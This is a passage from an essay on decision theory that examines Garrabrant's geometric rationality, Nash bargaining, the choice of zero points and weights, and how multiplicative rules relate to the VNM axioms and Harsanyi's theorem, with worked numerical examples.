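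If the coin lands heads, Garrabrant has $120, his first friend has $20 and Marge has $140. In the next round he stakes $24 on heads and his friend stakes $16 on tails, for a net bet of $8 on heads. After updating by Bayes' rule, Marge gives heads a probability of about 53 percent, so she also stakes $8 on heads and continues to match the pair's net bet.

This would not happen if everyone put all their money on the side they thought more likely. In the first round, Garrabrant's bet would cancel out his first friend's, and Marge would bet $200 on tails.

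Belief is another example. An agent that put all its confidence in the single most likely state of the world could change its mind just by dividing that state into several more detailed ones, because another state might then be the most likely. If it instead assigned confidence in proportion to probability, the total for the divided state would stay the same. Garrabrant points out that nobody recommends the winner-take-all approach for beliefs, although many people recommend it for wealth or utility. Regrouping can still change the result of bargaining, though, because bargaining between groups does not always give the same result as bargaining among all their members.

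### Where arithmetic averaging remains

Garrabrant would keep some arithmetic averages. Nash bargaining takes the arithmetic average of each person's utility over possible outcomes, and only then takes the geometric average of the results across people. In Thompson sampling, the best action under each hypothesis is the one with the highest ordinary expected reward, and the geometric average applies only between hypotheses. He calls the line between the two kinds of averaging the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means.

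Inside each cluster, the agent maximizes a total without caring how it is distributed among the parts. Garrabrant describes this as allowing the parts to exploit each other. If a cluster is too large, one part may get everything, as when a utilitarian gives all the resources to one person. If the clusters are too small, the agent may never maximize anything. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives the example of an agent that values ten things separately, such as dollars, bananas and pearls, but can obtain only one at a time. The agent might choose among the ten actions with equal probability.

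In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant shows how much the boundary can matter. An agent puts a weight of 2/3 on saving the world and 1/3 on playing video games. It might be in any of five kinds of world. An hour spent trying to save the world is twice as likely to succeed in world 2 as in world 1, three times as likely in world 3, and so on. The agent must choose what fraction pᵢ of its time to spend on saving the world in each world i.

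First, suppose the desire to play games is a single cluster covering all five worlds. The agent then maximizes

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

The best plan is to play games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the others. Garrabrant objects that this misrepresents what the agent wants. The agent may care about saving the world wherever it is, but its desire for games is local. Someone who wants to play a game tonight gets nothing from playing all night in some other possible world.

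He therefore gives games in each world a separate factor, 1 − pᵢ, with an exponent of 1/15, but keeps the desire to save the world as a single cluster. The agent now plays some games in every world.

| World | Time spent saving the world, one cluster for games | Time spent saving the world, five clusters for games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
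| 5 | 100% | 80% |

The new plan spends a fraction 1 − 1/i of the time in world i on saving the world. To see why it is best, let S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. Apart from a constant factor, the new product is the geometric mean of 15 numbers: ten copies of S and the five numbers 10i(1 − pᵢ). These add up to 150 whatever the agent does, so their arithmetic mean is always 10. Their geometric mean cannot exceed 10, and it reaches 10 only when all the numbers are equal. Setting 10i(1 − pᵢ) to 10 gives the plan in the table, which also makes S equal to 10.

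The change lowers S from 12 to 10, so the agent becomes less likely to save the world on average. The weights on the two desires are still 2/3 and 1/3, and both plans use a geometric average. They differ only because the agent counts its desire for games as local, a choice it has to make before it can multiply anything. Garrabrant says that where to draw the boundary depends on context and offers no general rule.

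### Is it only logarithmic utility?

The main objection to the proposal is that maximizing the geometric expectation of utility is just maximizing the expected logarithm of utility. If so, the agent is still maximizing expected utility, with a different utility function.

For a single positive quantity V, this is correct. StrivingForLegibility's 2024 equivalence result covers a whole family of averages, known as quasi-arithmetic means. To calculate one, apply an increasing function f to each value, take the ordinary expectation, and then undo f:

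M = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

M is the arithmetic expectation if f leaves V unchanged, the geometric expectation if f is the logarithm, and the harmonic expectation if f is −1/V. Applying the inverse of f does not change the ranking of lotteries, so an agent that maximizes M also maximizes the expected value of f(V) and has f(V) as its VNM utility.

A fair coin toss between 2 and 8 has an arithmetic expectation of 5, a geometric expectation of 4 and a harmonic expectation of 3.2. If the alternative is 4 for certain, an agent using the arithmetic expectation would prefer the toss, one using the geometric expectation would be indifferent, and one using the harmonic expectation would prefer the certain 4. We could also describe all three agents as using the arithmetic expectation but valuing the outcomes differently.

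Garrabrant's definition falls outside this family, as StrivingForLegibility also recognizes. Its logarithm is

p₁ ln E_L[U₁] + p₂ ln E_L[U₂] + … + pₙ ln E_L[Uₙ]

An agent that maximizes the product of expected utilities takes logarithms after averaging over outcomes, so it is not maximizing the expected value of any logarithm. It can prefer a coin flip between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) to either outcome, which no VNM utility function allows. The objection therefore succeeds against the geometric expectation of a single utility, including Kelly betting, but not against the product of expected utilities.

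Defenders of the geometric expectation reply that equivalent formulas can express different ideas. Garrabrant remarks that nobody would define multiplication as adding logarithms and then exponentiating, though this gives the right answer. A geometric expectation of wealth is an amount of money, but he finds it hard to say what a "log dollar" is. Two people might also agree on how good each outcome is but disagree on how to average, and it seems odd to insist that they have different values.

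The commenter who doubted that a geometric expectation of utility means anything responded with the example of programming a robot by giving it a score for each outcome. You would need to know how the robot averages scores before choosing them, because a robot that averaged geometrically would need different scores from one that averaged arithmetically. If the scores exist only to produce the right choices, the averaging rule is just part of the robot's code.

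Who is right depends on whether the numbers describe someone's choices between lotteries or measure something else, such as dollars or years of life. If they measure something else, the choice of average needs a justification, as would a claim that the value of money is logarithmic. Garrabrant's emphasis on natural features suggests he has such measurements in mind, but the utilities in Nash bargaining come from choices between lotteries.

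Many goals are also not quantities to maximize. A body needs to stay near 98.6°F, so more heat is not always better. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to represent this goal by multiplying two scores, one that rises with temperature and one that falls. With scores of T and 197.2 − T, the product is highest at 98.6°F. This works only between 0 and 197.2°F, because outside that range one of the scores is negative.

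### An agent that wants only paperclips

Garrabrant also suggests that people evolved to average geometrically. He cites their aversion to risk and their tendency to choose options in proportion to the probability that each is right, but he admits the case is weak and says he has not studied the data closely. He thinks some of his readers have abandoned this habit because of arguments for arithmetic averaging.

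One such argument involves an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it maximizes the geometric expectation of the total number of paperclips across all branches of a quantum multiverse, where every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. If the agent can affect only its own branch, its actions hardly change the total, and the logarithm of the total is almost a straight line over such a small range.

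With a trillion paperclips in other branches, for example, the agent would give up only about five billionths of a paperclip to replace an even chance of 0 or 200 paperclips with a guaranteed 100, so in practice it maximizes the expected number of paperclips in its own branch.

Garrabrant replies that the agent may have more influence than this assumes. If agents in other branches reason the same way, its decision partly determines what they do, so it should not treat their output as fixed. But he concedes that this reply fails when outcomes in different branches are not closely correlated. Even if the agent makes the same decision everywhere, chance events may average out across branches and leave it close to an arithmetic maximizer.

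His main objection is that the agent began by adding up paperclips across branches. If it instead took the geometric average of the number in each branch, it would care much more about branches with few paperclips. It would then spread the paperclips more evenly, but it would still want nothing but paperclips.

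## What the result depends on: zero points, weights and how values are divided

The paperclip agent's behavior depends on whether it gives each branch its own factor. An agent that multiplies values must also choose a weight and a zero point for each one. These choices can change the result completely, but the choice of units makes no difference, as Nash's axioms require. The zero point is especially hard to choose because it can't be inferred from the preferences a value represents.

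### Moving one zero

Suppose two values share one unit of a resource, such as a day of an agent's time. The first gets x and the second gets 1 − x. If each value scores zero when it gets none of the resource, the product x(1 − x) is highest when each gets half.

Now add 1 to the first value's utility in every outcome. Its preferences stay the same, even between lotteries, but the product becomes

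(1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x²

which is highest at x = 0, so the first value gets nothing. An agent using a weighted sum would not change its choice, because every option's score would rise by the same amount.

If we add c instead of 1, the best split is x = (1 − c)/2 for any c between −1 and 1. The added amount counts as something the first value has already received, so the second value gets a larger share when c is positive.

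Changing the weights can offset a misplaced zero, but only for a particular set of options. With exponents a and b, the first value's best share is

x = (a − bc)/(a + b)

or nothing if this is negative. When c is 1, exponents of 3 and 1 bring the first value back to one half. If the agent has two units to divide, however, the same exponents give the first value 62.5 percent.

A badly placed zero can let a value with almost no weight determine the whole outcome. With exponents of 0.99 and 0.01, the first value gets nothing once c reaches 99. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for two moral theories. A theory with 1 percent credence can determine the choice if the other theory's zero is far enough below all the available options. Disagreement is then so much worse for the other theory than any option that the differences between options hardly change its factor in the product.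 Nash's rule therefore resists fanaticism only if the zeros are in reasonable places.

### No agreement, no wealth or the worst outcome

For two people who are really bargaining, the obvious zero point is what each would get without a deal. If they are dividing 10 units and the first could get 4 alone while the second would get nothing, Nash's rule gives them 7 and 3, so that each gains 3. If the zero point were having nothing, they would get 5 each. That may seem fairer, but the first person would refuse it if they could get 6 alone.

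A natural zero, such as having no wealth, does not depend on anyone's alternatives, but it still requires judgment, such as what to count as wealth. A Kelly bettor with $100 in the bank stakes $20 on a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads at even odds. If the bettor also counts a guaranteed $100 payment due next month, the stake rises to $40.

A different problem with the no-agreement outcome is that people can change it on purpose. Suppose neither person would get anything without a deal, so they divide the 10 units equally. Before the talks, the first person commits to sabotage if the talks fail, which would leave the first person with −1 and the second with −3. The product of gains is now (x + 1)(13 − x), where x is the first person's share. This product is largest at x = 6, so the first person gets 6 units instead of 5, and the sabotage never happens if they reach a deal.

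The essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that people who choose a fallback to hurt the other side will regret it if talks fail. It suggests a fallback in which each side does the best it can for itself, given what the other would do. This rules out the sabotage, which hurts the saboteur too. But the prospect of regret does not remove the incentive to make the threat, which in this example benefits the saboteur on average unless talks fail more than half the time.

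In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) distinguish the current situation from the threat and let the final allocation depend on both. They also drop Nash's symmetry axiom. The result is a class of solutions with no simple formula.

One person's values cannot literally threaten each other, but setting zero at the worst available outcome can have a similar effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He can fund one of four proposals:

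| Proposal | All-species score | Humans-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would choose the rat experiments. Yet if Abdullah gives the theories equal credence, the presence of that proposal can change what he funds.

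| Zero point | Zeros for the two theories | Choice under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the four proposals | −50 and 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst of the other three | 10 and 0 | Disease eradication |
| Funding nothing, if both theories score it 0 | 0 and 0 | Disease eradication |
| An even chance of each theory's favorite | 15 and 5 | A lottery with a 78% chance of disease eradication and a 22% chance of leaflets |

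If the all-species theory's gain is measured from −50, switching from disease eradication to cash transfers reduces it by only about 8 percent, from 65 to 60. The switch raises the humans-only theory's gain by 11 percent. If the all-species theory's gain is measured from 10, the same switch eliminates it. The rat experiments therefore work like a threat against the all-species theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to set the zero without counting options that are worse for one theory and no better for the other. That solves the problem in this case, but the options that still count can move the zero without being chosen. If the vegan group withdraws its application, the worst remaining scores are 10 and 9, and Abdullah should toss a coin between cash transfers and disease eradication. Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives does not prevent this, because it applies only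 when the zero stays fixed.

One can also measure values down from an ideal instead of up from a fallback. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, notes that Nash's axioms give different results when applied to gains over no agreement than when applied to sacrifices from an ideal. He looks for rules that give the same answer both ways. When each person's gains run from 0 to 1, the result of such a rule must lie between the option with the highest total and the best option with equal gains.

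Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set the zero by giving each moral theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. The fallback is that each theory spends its own share. In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favors creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. She can divide her savings among a fertility charity, a contraception charity and a malaria charity, in fractions f, c and m. The theories score the result as

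10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory's half of the money goes to the charity it ranks highest, the effects cancel and both scores are zero. Giving everything to the malaria charity scores 3 on both theories and has the highest product.

Credence affects the result here through the zero point, because the two factors have equal exponents. If Jane had 90 percent credence in the first theory, the fallback would score 8 and −8 under the two theories. Nash's rule would then give about 78 percent of her money to the fertility charity and 22 percent to the malaria charity. Both theories rank this split above spending each theory's share separately.

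### Losses, ties and opposed values

Two negative scores multiply to a positive number, so before multiplying the scores, an agent must reject any option that falls below the zero point of any value. An option that puts one value 0.01 below its zero point is rejected, however much it helps the others.

Ruling out options that put anyone below their zero point sometimes rules out every option. Suppose two departments have budgets of 10 and 6, and their firm has to cut the total from 16 to 12. If the zero points are the current budgets, every possible split puts at least one department below its zero point. If the zero points are budgets of 0, maximizing the product gives each department 6, so the first takes the whole cut. If the firm instead uses the minimums the departments need to operate, say 4 and 2, the departments get 7 and 5.

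When one value cannot rise above zero, all the options that pass the filter tie with a product of zero, however good they are for the other values. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of George, who could buy his dream car or donate the money to prevent malaria. He has some credence in a theory that requires him to donate, but the commonsense theory he mostly believes treats both choices as equally good. No deal can benefit the commonsense theory, so the options tie. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may either donate everything or spend the commonsense theory's share on the car, and they like the freedom this gives him. But donating everything is better under one theory and no worse under the other, so the Pareto condition they list among Nash's axioms would favor it.

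An agent could leave out any value on which no option scores above zero and multiply the rest, but then a tiny change in scores could change its choice abruptly. Suppose one option scores (9, 0) and another scores (1, 0). The agent ignores the second value and takes the first option. If the second option instead scores (1, 0.001), the second value counts again, and the agent chooses a lottery that gives the second option about a 56 percent chance. Because units do not matter, the gain of 0.001 has as much influence as a gain of a million would. This is related to the failure of continuity at zero.

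Two values that are exactly opposed, so that every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, cause a more serious deadlock. If the fallback is an outcome that could actually happen, no option can benefit both values, so any option that passes the filter leaves both at zero. If a third value could gain 100 without affecting either of them, the product would be 100 × 0 × 0 = 0, and the agent would be indifferent between this improvement and the fallback.

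Abram Demski concedes that his proposal, in which an agent's hypotheses about its values bargain with each other, has this problem when some hypotheses are exact or approximate opposites. If the set of hypotheses is broad enough for each to have an exact opposite, no option improves on the fallback for all of them. He suggests the agent might instead look for options that are good for a large enough coalition of hypotheses. Leaving exact opposites out of the product would also let the third value gain, but it would not help with near opposites, which may each have a tiny gain available and so keep their full influence.

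The deadlock depends on the fallback being possible. The two values that shared a day were also opposed, as long as the agent used the whole day. They did not block each other because each value's zero point was getting no time, and that could not happen to both.

Even without a third value, opposed theories may have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless an agent pushes a man into its path. The agent has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90 percent in one that forbids it. If each theory has a chance of deciding equal to its credence, no deal is better for both than this lottery, so a 10 percent chance of pushing remains. One of the three authors finds randomizing plausible here, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider taking the most probable option, which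 here is not pushing. That avoids the lottery, but it lets the theory with the higher credence decide alone at the last step.

### Counting a value twice

If an agent gives health a fraction x of the day and family the rest, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest when each gets half. If the agent counts health twice, perhaps as "staying fit" and "avoiding illness", the product becomes x²(1 − x), which is largest when health gets two-thirds of the day. Giving each copy of health an exponent of ½ restores the even split.

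A weighted sum also needs this correction. Dividing credence among moral theories makes the correction automatically, but an ordinary list of values has no fixed total to divide. Staying fit and avoiding illness also overlap only partly, so the agent has to judge how much.

The link between duplicates and weights also appears in bargaining theory. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) studies what happens when players are replicated. Later economists studied bargaining by groups. *A group bargaining solution* (Chae and Heidhues, 2004) applies Nash's solution both within groups and between them. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues) analyzes a formula in which each person's exponent is 1 divided by the size of their group.

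If three people divide one unit and bargain separately, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as a group, they get a quarter each and the third person gets half. Joining a group can therefore leave someone worse off, which economists call the Harsanyi paradox. Bergantiños and colleagues think this matters less when people cannot leave their groups, as with local governments whose countries are negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions.

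In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) describe a family of rules that make a group's bargaining power proportional to its size raised to a power α. With α = 0, every group has the same power, as in the example above. With α = 1, power is proportional to size, so the three people again get a third each. For an agent's values, α = 0 is suitable when two values are the same thing under different names, and α = 1 when they are distinct and each deserves full weight, but the product doesn't determine which case applies.

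### Bargaining between groups

Even with the right weights, a bargain between groups can differ from one among all their members. The December 2025 reconstruction of Garrabrant's ideas traces the difference to the groups' fallbacks. Suppose two groups have two members each, and each group scores an option by the product of its members' gains. Each group also has a fallback score, D₁ or D₂, for what it could achieve without the other. The groups therefore maximize

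(u₁u₂ − D₁)(u₃u₄ − D₂) = u₁u₂u₃u₄ − D₂u₁u₂ − D₁u₃u₄ + D₁D₂

The first term on the right is the product for a bargain among all four people. The last term is constant, but the two middle terms can change which option is best.

For example, suppose three people can divide 12 units if they cooperate, but each gets nothing alone. If they bargain as individuals, they get 4 each. Now suppose the first two could get 2 each without the third. If those two bargain as a group, their fallback score is 2 × 2 = 4, and the chosen division maximizes (u₁u₂ − 4)u₃. The first two then get about 4.3 each and the third gets about 3.4. If the three instead bargained as individuals with zero points of 2, 2 and 0, they would get about 4.7, 4.7 and 2.7.

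The results would match if three conditions held. First, each group's fallback score must be zero, which happens when at least one of its members gains nothing from the group unless the groups cooperate. Second, each person's own zero must be the same in both kinds of bargain. Third, each group's weight must equal the sum of its members' weights. For instance, if the group of the first two people had the same weight as the third person, the shares would be 3, 3 and 6 even with a fallback score of zero.

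How decisions are grouped also matters, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt showed with their problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it is capable of deciding on now. Someone who faces two choices can usually settle both at once, so the theories should bargain over both together. Nobody can settle a lifetime of choices at once, so there is a principled limit on how many to group. But the right choice then depends on planning ability, and two people with the same values, weights and zeros may have to act differently because one of them can plan further ahead.

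## Which axioms each kind of product keeps or breaks

An agent's zero points, weights and groupings determine which numbers it multiplies. Whether its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms depends mostly on whether it multiplies before or after averaging. The examples below assume that the agent has fixed its zero points and weights and that, unless stated otherwise, every component utility runs from 0 to 1.

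Every kind of product keeps completeness and transitivity. Each gives every lottery a single number, so any two lotteries can be compared and the ranking has no cycles. The differences concern continuity and independence.

### Products that work as ordinary utilities

An agent that maximizes the expected product of outcome scores simply uses the product as its utility for each outcome. Write W(L) for the expected product of a lottery L. If the agent faces L with probability p and some third lottery N otherwise, the expected product is

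pW(L) + (1 − p)W(N)

Replacing L with another lottery M gives pW(M) + (1 − p)W(N). The values of the two mixtures differ by p × (W(L) − W(M)), which has the same sign as W(L) − W(M), so independence holds. Continuity holds too, because the value of a mixture of L and N passes through every value between W(N) and W(L) as p rises from 0 to 1.

This rule still works when some scores are zero. The outcome (1, 0) has a product of 0, but a lottery with a 25 percent chance of (1, 1) and a 75 percent chance of (1, 0) has an expected product of 0.25, which makes it as good as a certain (0.5, 0.5).

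The same argument applies to the geometric expectation of a single positive utility V, with ln V in place of the product, and so to Kelly betting. *On The Independence Axiom* nevertheless counts people who maximize long-run growth among those who violate independence, because the utility function in Peters's method depends on how wealth grows. But that function does not depend on the third lottery in a mixture. For any one kind of growth, someone who maximizes growth is maximizing the expected value of one function and so satisfies the axiom.

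### When a utility can be zero

The geometric expectation behaves differently once V can be zero. A lottery that pays 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise has the geometric expectation

G = 4^p × 0^(1 − p)

This is 0 for every p below 1 and jumps to 4 when p reaches 1. Continuity requires some p at which the lottery is as good as getting 1 for certain, but no such p exists.

Strict independence fails as well. The agent prefers a certain 4 to a certain 1. If we mix each with an equal chance of 0, both mixtures have a value of 0 (4^½ × 0^½ = 1^½ × 0^½ = 0), so the agent no longer prefers one to the other. Any chance of zero, however small, has this effect. The agent is therefore indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of zero and a near certainty of it, which is absurd if zero means ruin.

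Mixing can turn a preference into a tie here, but it never reverses one. If one option is at least as good as another, it remains so after mixing, so this direction of the axiom holds. The converse fails, because the mixtures tie even though 4 and 1 do not.

One natural repair is for the agent to compare the chances of zero first, and use the geometric expectation of the remaining outcomes only when those chances are equal. This restores independence but not continuity, since the agent still won't accept even a slightly higher chance of zero, whatever the prize.

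The agent could instead replace zero with a small positive floor. This restores all four axioms, but the agent's choices then depend on the size of the floor, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one size to another. Suppose an agent with a utility of 1 can take a gamble that either doubles it or drops it to the floor. With a floor of one millionth, the agent takes the gamble if the chance of dropping is at most about 4.8 percent. With a floor of one trillionth, the limit is about 2.4 percent.

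### A couple choosing where to live

The product of expected utilities satisfies continuity even when some scores are zero. A small chance of zero lowers a component's average only slightly, and the product of the averages changes smoothly with the probabilities. However, this product violates independence, as Garrabrant's example of a married couple illustrates.

Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Garrabrant describes their preferences in words, and the numbers here are one way to quantify them.

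| City | Bob's utility | Alice's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| California | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

If the choice is between Atlanta and Boston, they move to Boston. But they think there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California next week. They will go to California if the offer comes, and they need a plan in case it does not.

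| Plan if there is no offer | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.277 |
| Boston | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.270 |

Now they prefer Atlanta. Both plans have an 80 percent chance of California, so an agent that satisfied independence would ignore that chance and still prefer Boston.

The reversal follows from the percentage rule. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston cuts Bob's utility by 60 percent and raises Alice's by 50 percent, which lowers the product. With California likely, Bob already expects so much that the same choice costs him only about 7 percent, while Alice gains 10 percent. If q is the chance of an offer, Atlanta's advantage over Boston is

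0.06 × (1 − q) × (2q − 1)

which is negative when q is below one half and positive when it is above. A couple that multiplied within each outcome would keep Boston as the fallback, since the expected products are 0.270 for Boston and 0.258 for Atlanta.

The product of expected utilities also ranks the coin flip between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) above both of its outcomes, which violates independence. Under independence, if A and B are equally good, mixing each with A at even odds must produce two equally good lotteries. Mixing A with itself gives A, and mixing B with A gives the coin flip, so the flip must be exactly as good as A.

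This last condition, that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either, is weaker than independence. Economists call it betweenness, and *On The Independence Axiom* lists it among several weaker conditions on which they have built alternatives to expected utility. The product of expected utilities fails betweenness too. With two equally weighted components, the product belongs to another family on the essay's list, quadratic utility, in which probabilities are multiplied by each other. Each factor is linear in the probabilities, so the product is quadratic.

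An agent that prefers randomizing can choose a gamble even when it ranks every possible outcome below a sure option it turned down. For example, the agent also prefers this coin flip to a certain (0.4, 0.4), which it values at 0.16, although it values either result of the flip at only 0.09. No agent that maximizes expected utility would do this.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the strongest argument that a group such as Alice and Bob should add their utilities. Its theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group follows the Pareto principle for lotteries. Under this principle, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better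 for someone, it is better for the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, plus an arbitrary constant.

Harsanyi originally required only that the group be indifferent whenever everyone in it is (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*). That is enough to derive a weighted sum, but the weights can then be positive, negative or zero.

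Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than two coin flips. Suppose two people each have utilities from 0 to 1, and let W be the group's utility, with W(0, 0) set to 0. In the first flip, heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0). In the second, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b). Both people face the same chances in the two flips, so by unanimity the group must be indifferent between them:

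½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

Doubling both sides gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Unanimity then settles the two terms on the right. For the first person, a utility of a is by definition as good as a chance a of getting 1 and otherwise 0. The second person gets 0 in either case, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the second person, and therefore

W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b

where w₁ is W(1, 0) and w₂ is W(0, 1). The proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for the other. Its first step is the comparison of coin flips that decision analysts use to test whether a person's utility is additive.

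A group that multiplies its members' VNM utilities must give up one of the three assumptions. The product of expected utilities satisfies unanimity, at least while everyone's expected utility is positive, but violates independence for the group. The product of outcome scores satisfies all the VNM axioms, so it must sometimes conflict with a unanimous preference.

For example, compare a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a certain (0.4, 0.4). The flip gives each component an expected utility of 0.5, so it is better for both. But the product is 0 however the coin lands, and the certain outcome has a product of 0.16, so the agent takes the certain outcome. It would even take a certain (0.01, 0.01), although the flip gives each component 0.49 more expected utility.

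Between certain outcomes with positive scores, the rule never overrides unanimity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several authors who defend accepting the Pareto principle for outcomes but not for lotteries. How serious it is to override unanimity about lotteries depends on what the components are. If they are two people, they can fairly complain that the group has turned down a gamble both of them wanted. If they are the lifespan and performance of a machine part, overriding them is plainly right. A part that will either work perfectly but fail at once or last for years without working is certain to be worthless, although each attribute has an even chance of being perfect.

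Another way to reconcile the theorem with multiplication starts from the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem adds VNM utilities, which need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the sum favours people who are worse off. They conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk.

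If utility is instead the logarithm of well-being, adding utilities ranks outcomes by the product of well-being levels. A group can therefore multiply well-being and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions, as long as its members judge their own gambles by expected log well-being. In the coin-flip example, neither member would then accept an even chance of zero well-being, so the group has no unanimous preference to override.

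The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no group ranking can maximize expected utility and respect unanimity, apart from trivial cases. With two people and two possible states of the world, the group's expected utility has two terms, one for each state, but a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities has four, one for each person in each state. The four terms can reduce to two if the people share either their probabilities or their utilities. When they differ in both, adding has the same kind of problem as multiplying. This matters more for couples and companies than for a single agent, whose values normally all rely on one set of beliefs.

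### The case for tossing a coin

Harsanyi's conclusion depends on the assumption that a group should satisfy independence, which Diamond (1967) attacked in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose a benefit can go to only one of two people, who have equal claims to it, and it makes no difference to society which of them gets it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the benefit to the first person outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

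*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives a version of the problem in which a parent has one indivisible gift and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but strictly prefers to toss a coin. The product of expected utilities fits this preference, since it recommends a coin toss for any prize that two people cannot share.

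A parent who satisfies independence and is indifferent between the children is also indifferent about tossing a coin, so the axiom permits the toss. But such a parent would not give up anything to make the choice fair, even a minute to look for a coin. Diamond's and Machina's examples are persuasive because most of us would give up something for fairness.

After the toss, the losing child could ask for another one, since the parent prefers a toss to giving the gift to either child outright. The parent can answer that the child has already had a fair chance. Whether someone could exploit an agent that reasons this way is disputed. Machina replies that arguments for exploitability assume separability, which such agents reject. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls this reply "quite compelling".

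The computer engineer Wei Dai reached a similar problem without appealing to fairness. He imagined two AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and they could both fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or converting half the universe each. They would therefore like to merge into a single AI that they both trust.

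Suppose the merged AI would have a 99 percent chance of success if it made staples and a 98 percent chance if it made paperclips. If it maximized the sum of the two utilities, it would make staples and the paperclip AI would get nothing, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Dai thought each AI would insist on something close to a 50 percent chance of success. Tossing a coin to choose the product would give them 49.5 and 49 percent, but no expected utility maximizer strictly prefers the toss to both of its outcomes. The two AIs, though each rational by the usual standard, might therefore agree to merge only if the merged AI did not meet that standard.

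The 50 percent figure assumes the AIs are about equally strong. An AI with a 30 percent chance of winning a war should accept anything above 30 percent. The AIs can also simply avoid the problem by tossing a trusted coin first and then building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. That successor satisfies all four axioms. Dai's example is therefore good evidence that parties to an agreement can have reason to randomize, as Nash's rule recommends, but weaker evidence that a single agent should keep preferring lotteries to their outcomes.

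### Fairness as part of the outcome

A common defence of independence is that these examples leave relevant details out of the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome has argued that if a lottery is better because it is fair, its fairness belongs in the description of what happens. "The first child gets the gift after a fair toss" and "the first child gets the gift because the parent chose her" are then different outcomes. The coin toss is no longer a mixture of the parent's two other options, so preferring it doesn't violate independence.

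Redescribing the outcomes also lets an additive rule favour the toss, so the parent would not need a product to justify it. If a fair chance is worth 0.1 to the child who loses, the toss has a total utility of 1.1, while giving the gift to either child outright has a total of 1.

The same approach can be applied to Alice and Bob by making the value of Atlanta depend on what else might have happened. With an 80 percent chance of California, expected utility reproduces the couple's figures exactly if California is worth 0.3, Boston 0.15, and Atlanta 0.186 instead of 0.09. But if the chance had been 60 percent, Atlanta would have to be worth 0.162. In general, its value must be

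0.09 + 0.12q

where q is the chance of the offer. Recording that Bob did not get the job is therefore not enough. The description of life in Atlanta has to include how likely the job once was.

Critics reply that this makes the independence axiom trivial. If outcomes may include the probabilities of things that did not happen, any two different lotteries can be described as having no outcome in common, so no preference can violate independence. Even the choices in Allais's example would satisfy it, since getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 would count as a different outcome from getting nothing when that was the most likely result anyway. Because the axiom would then permit every pattern of choice, it could not support Harsanyi's conclusion or any other.

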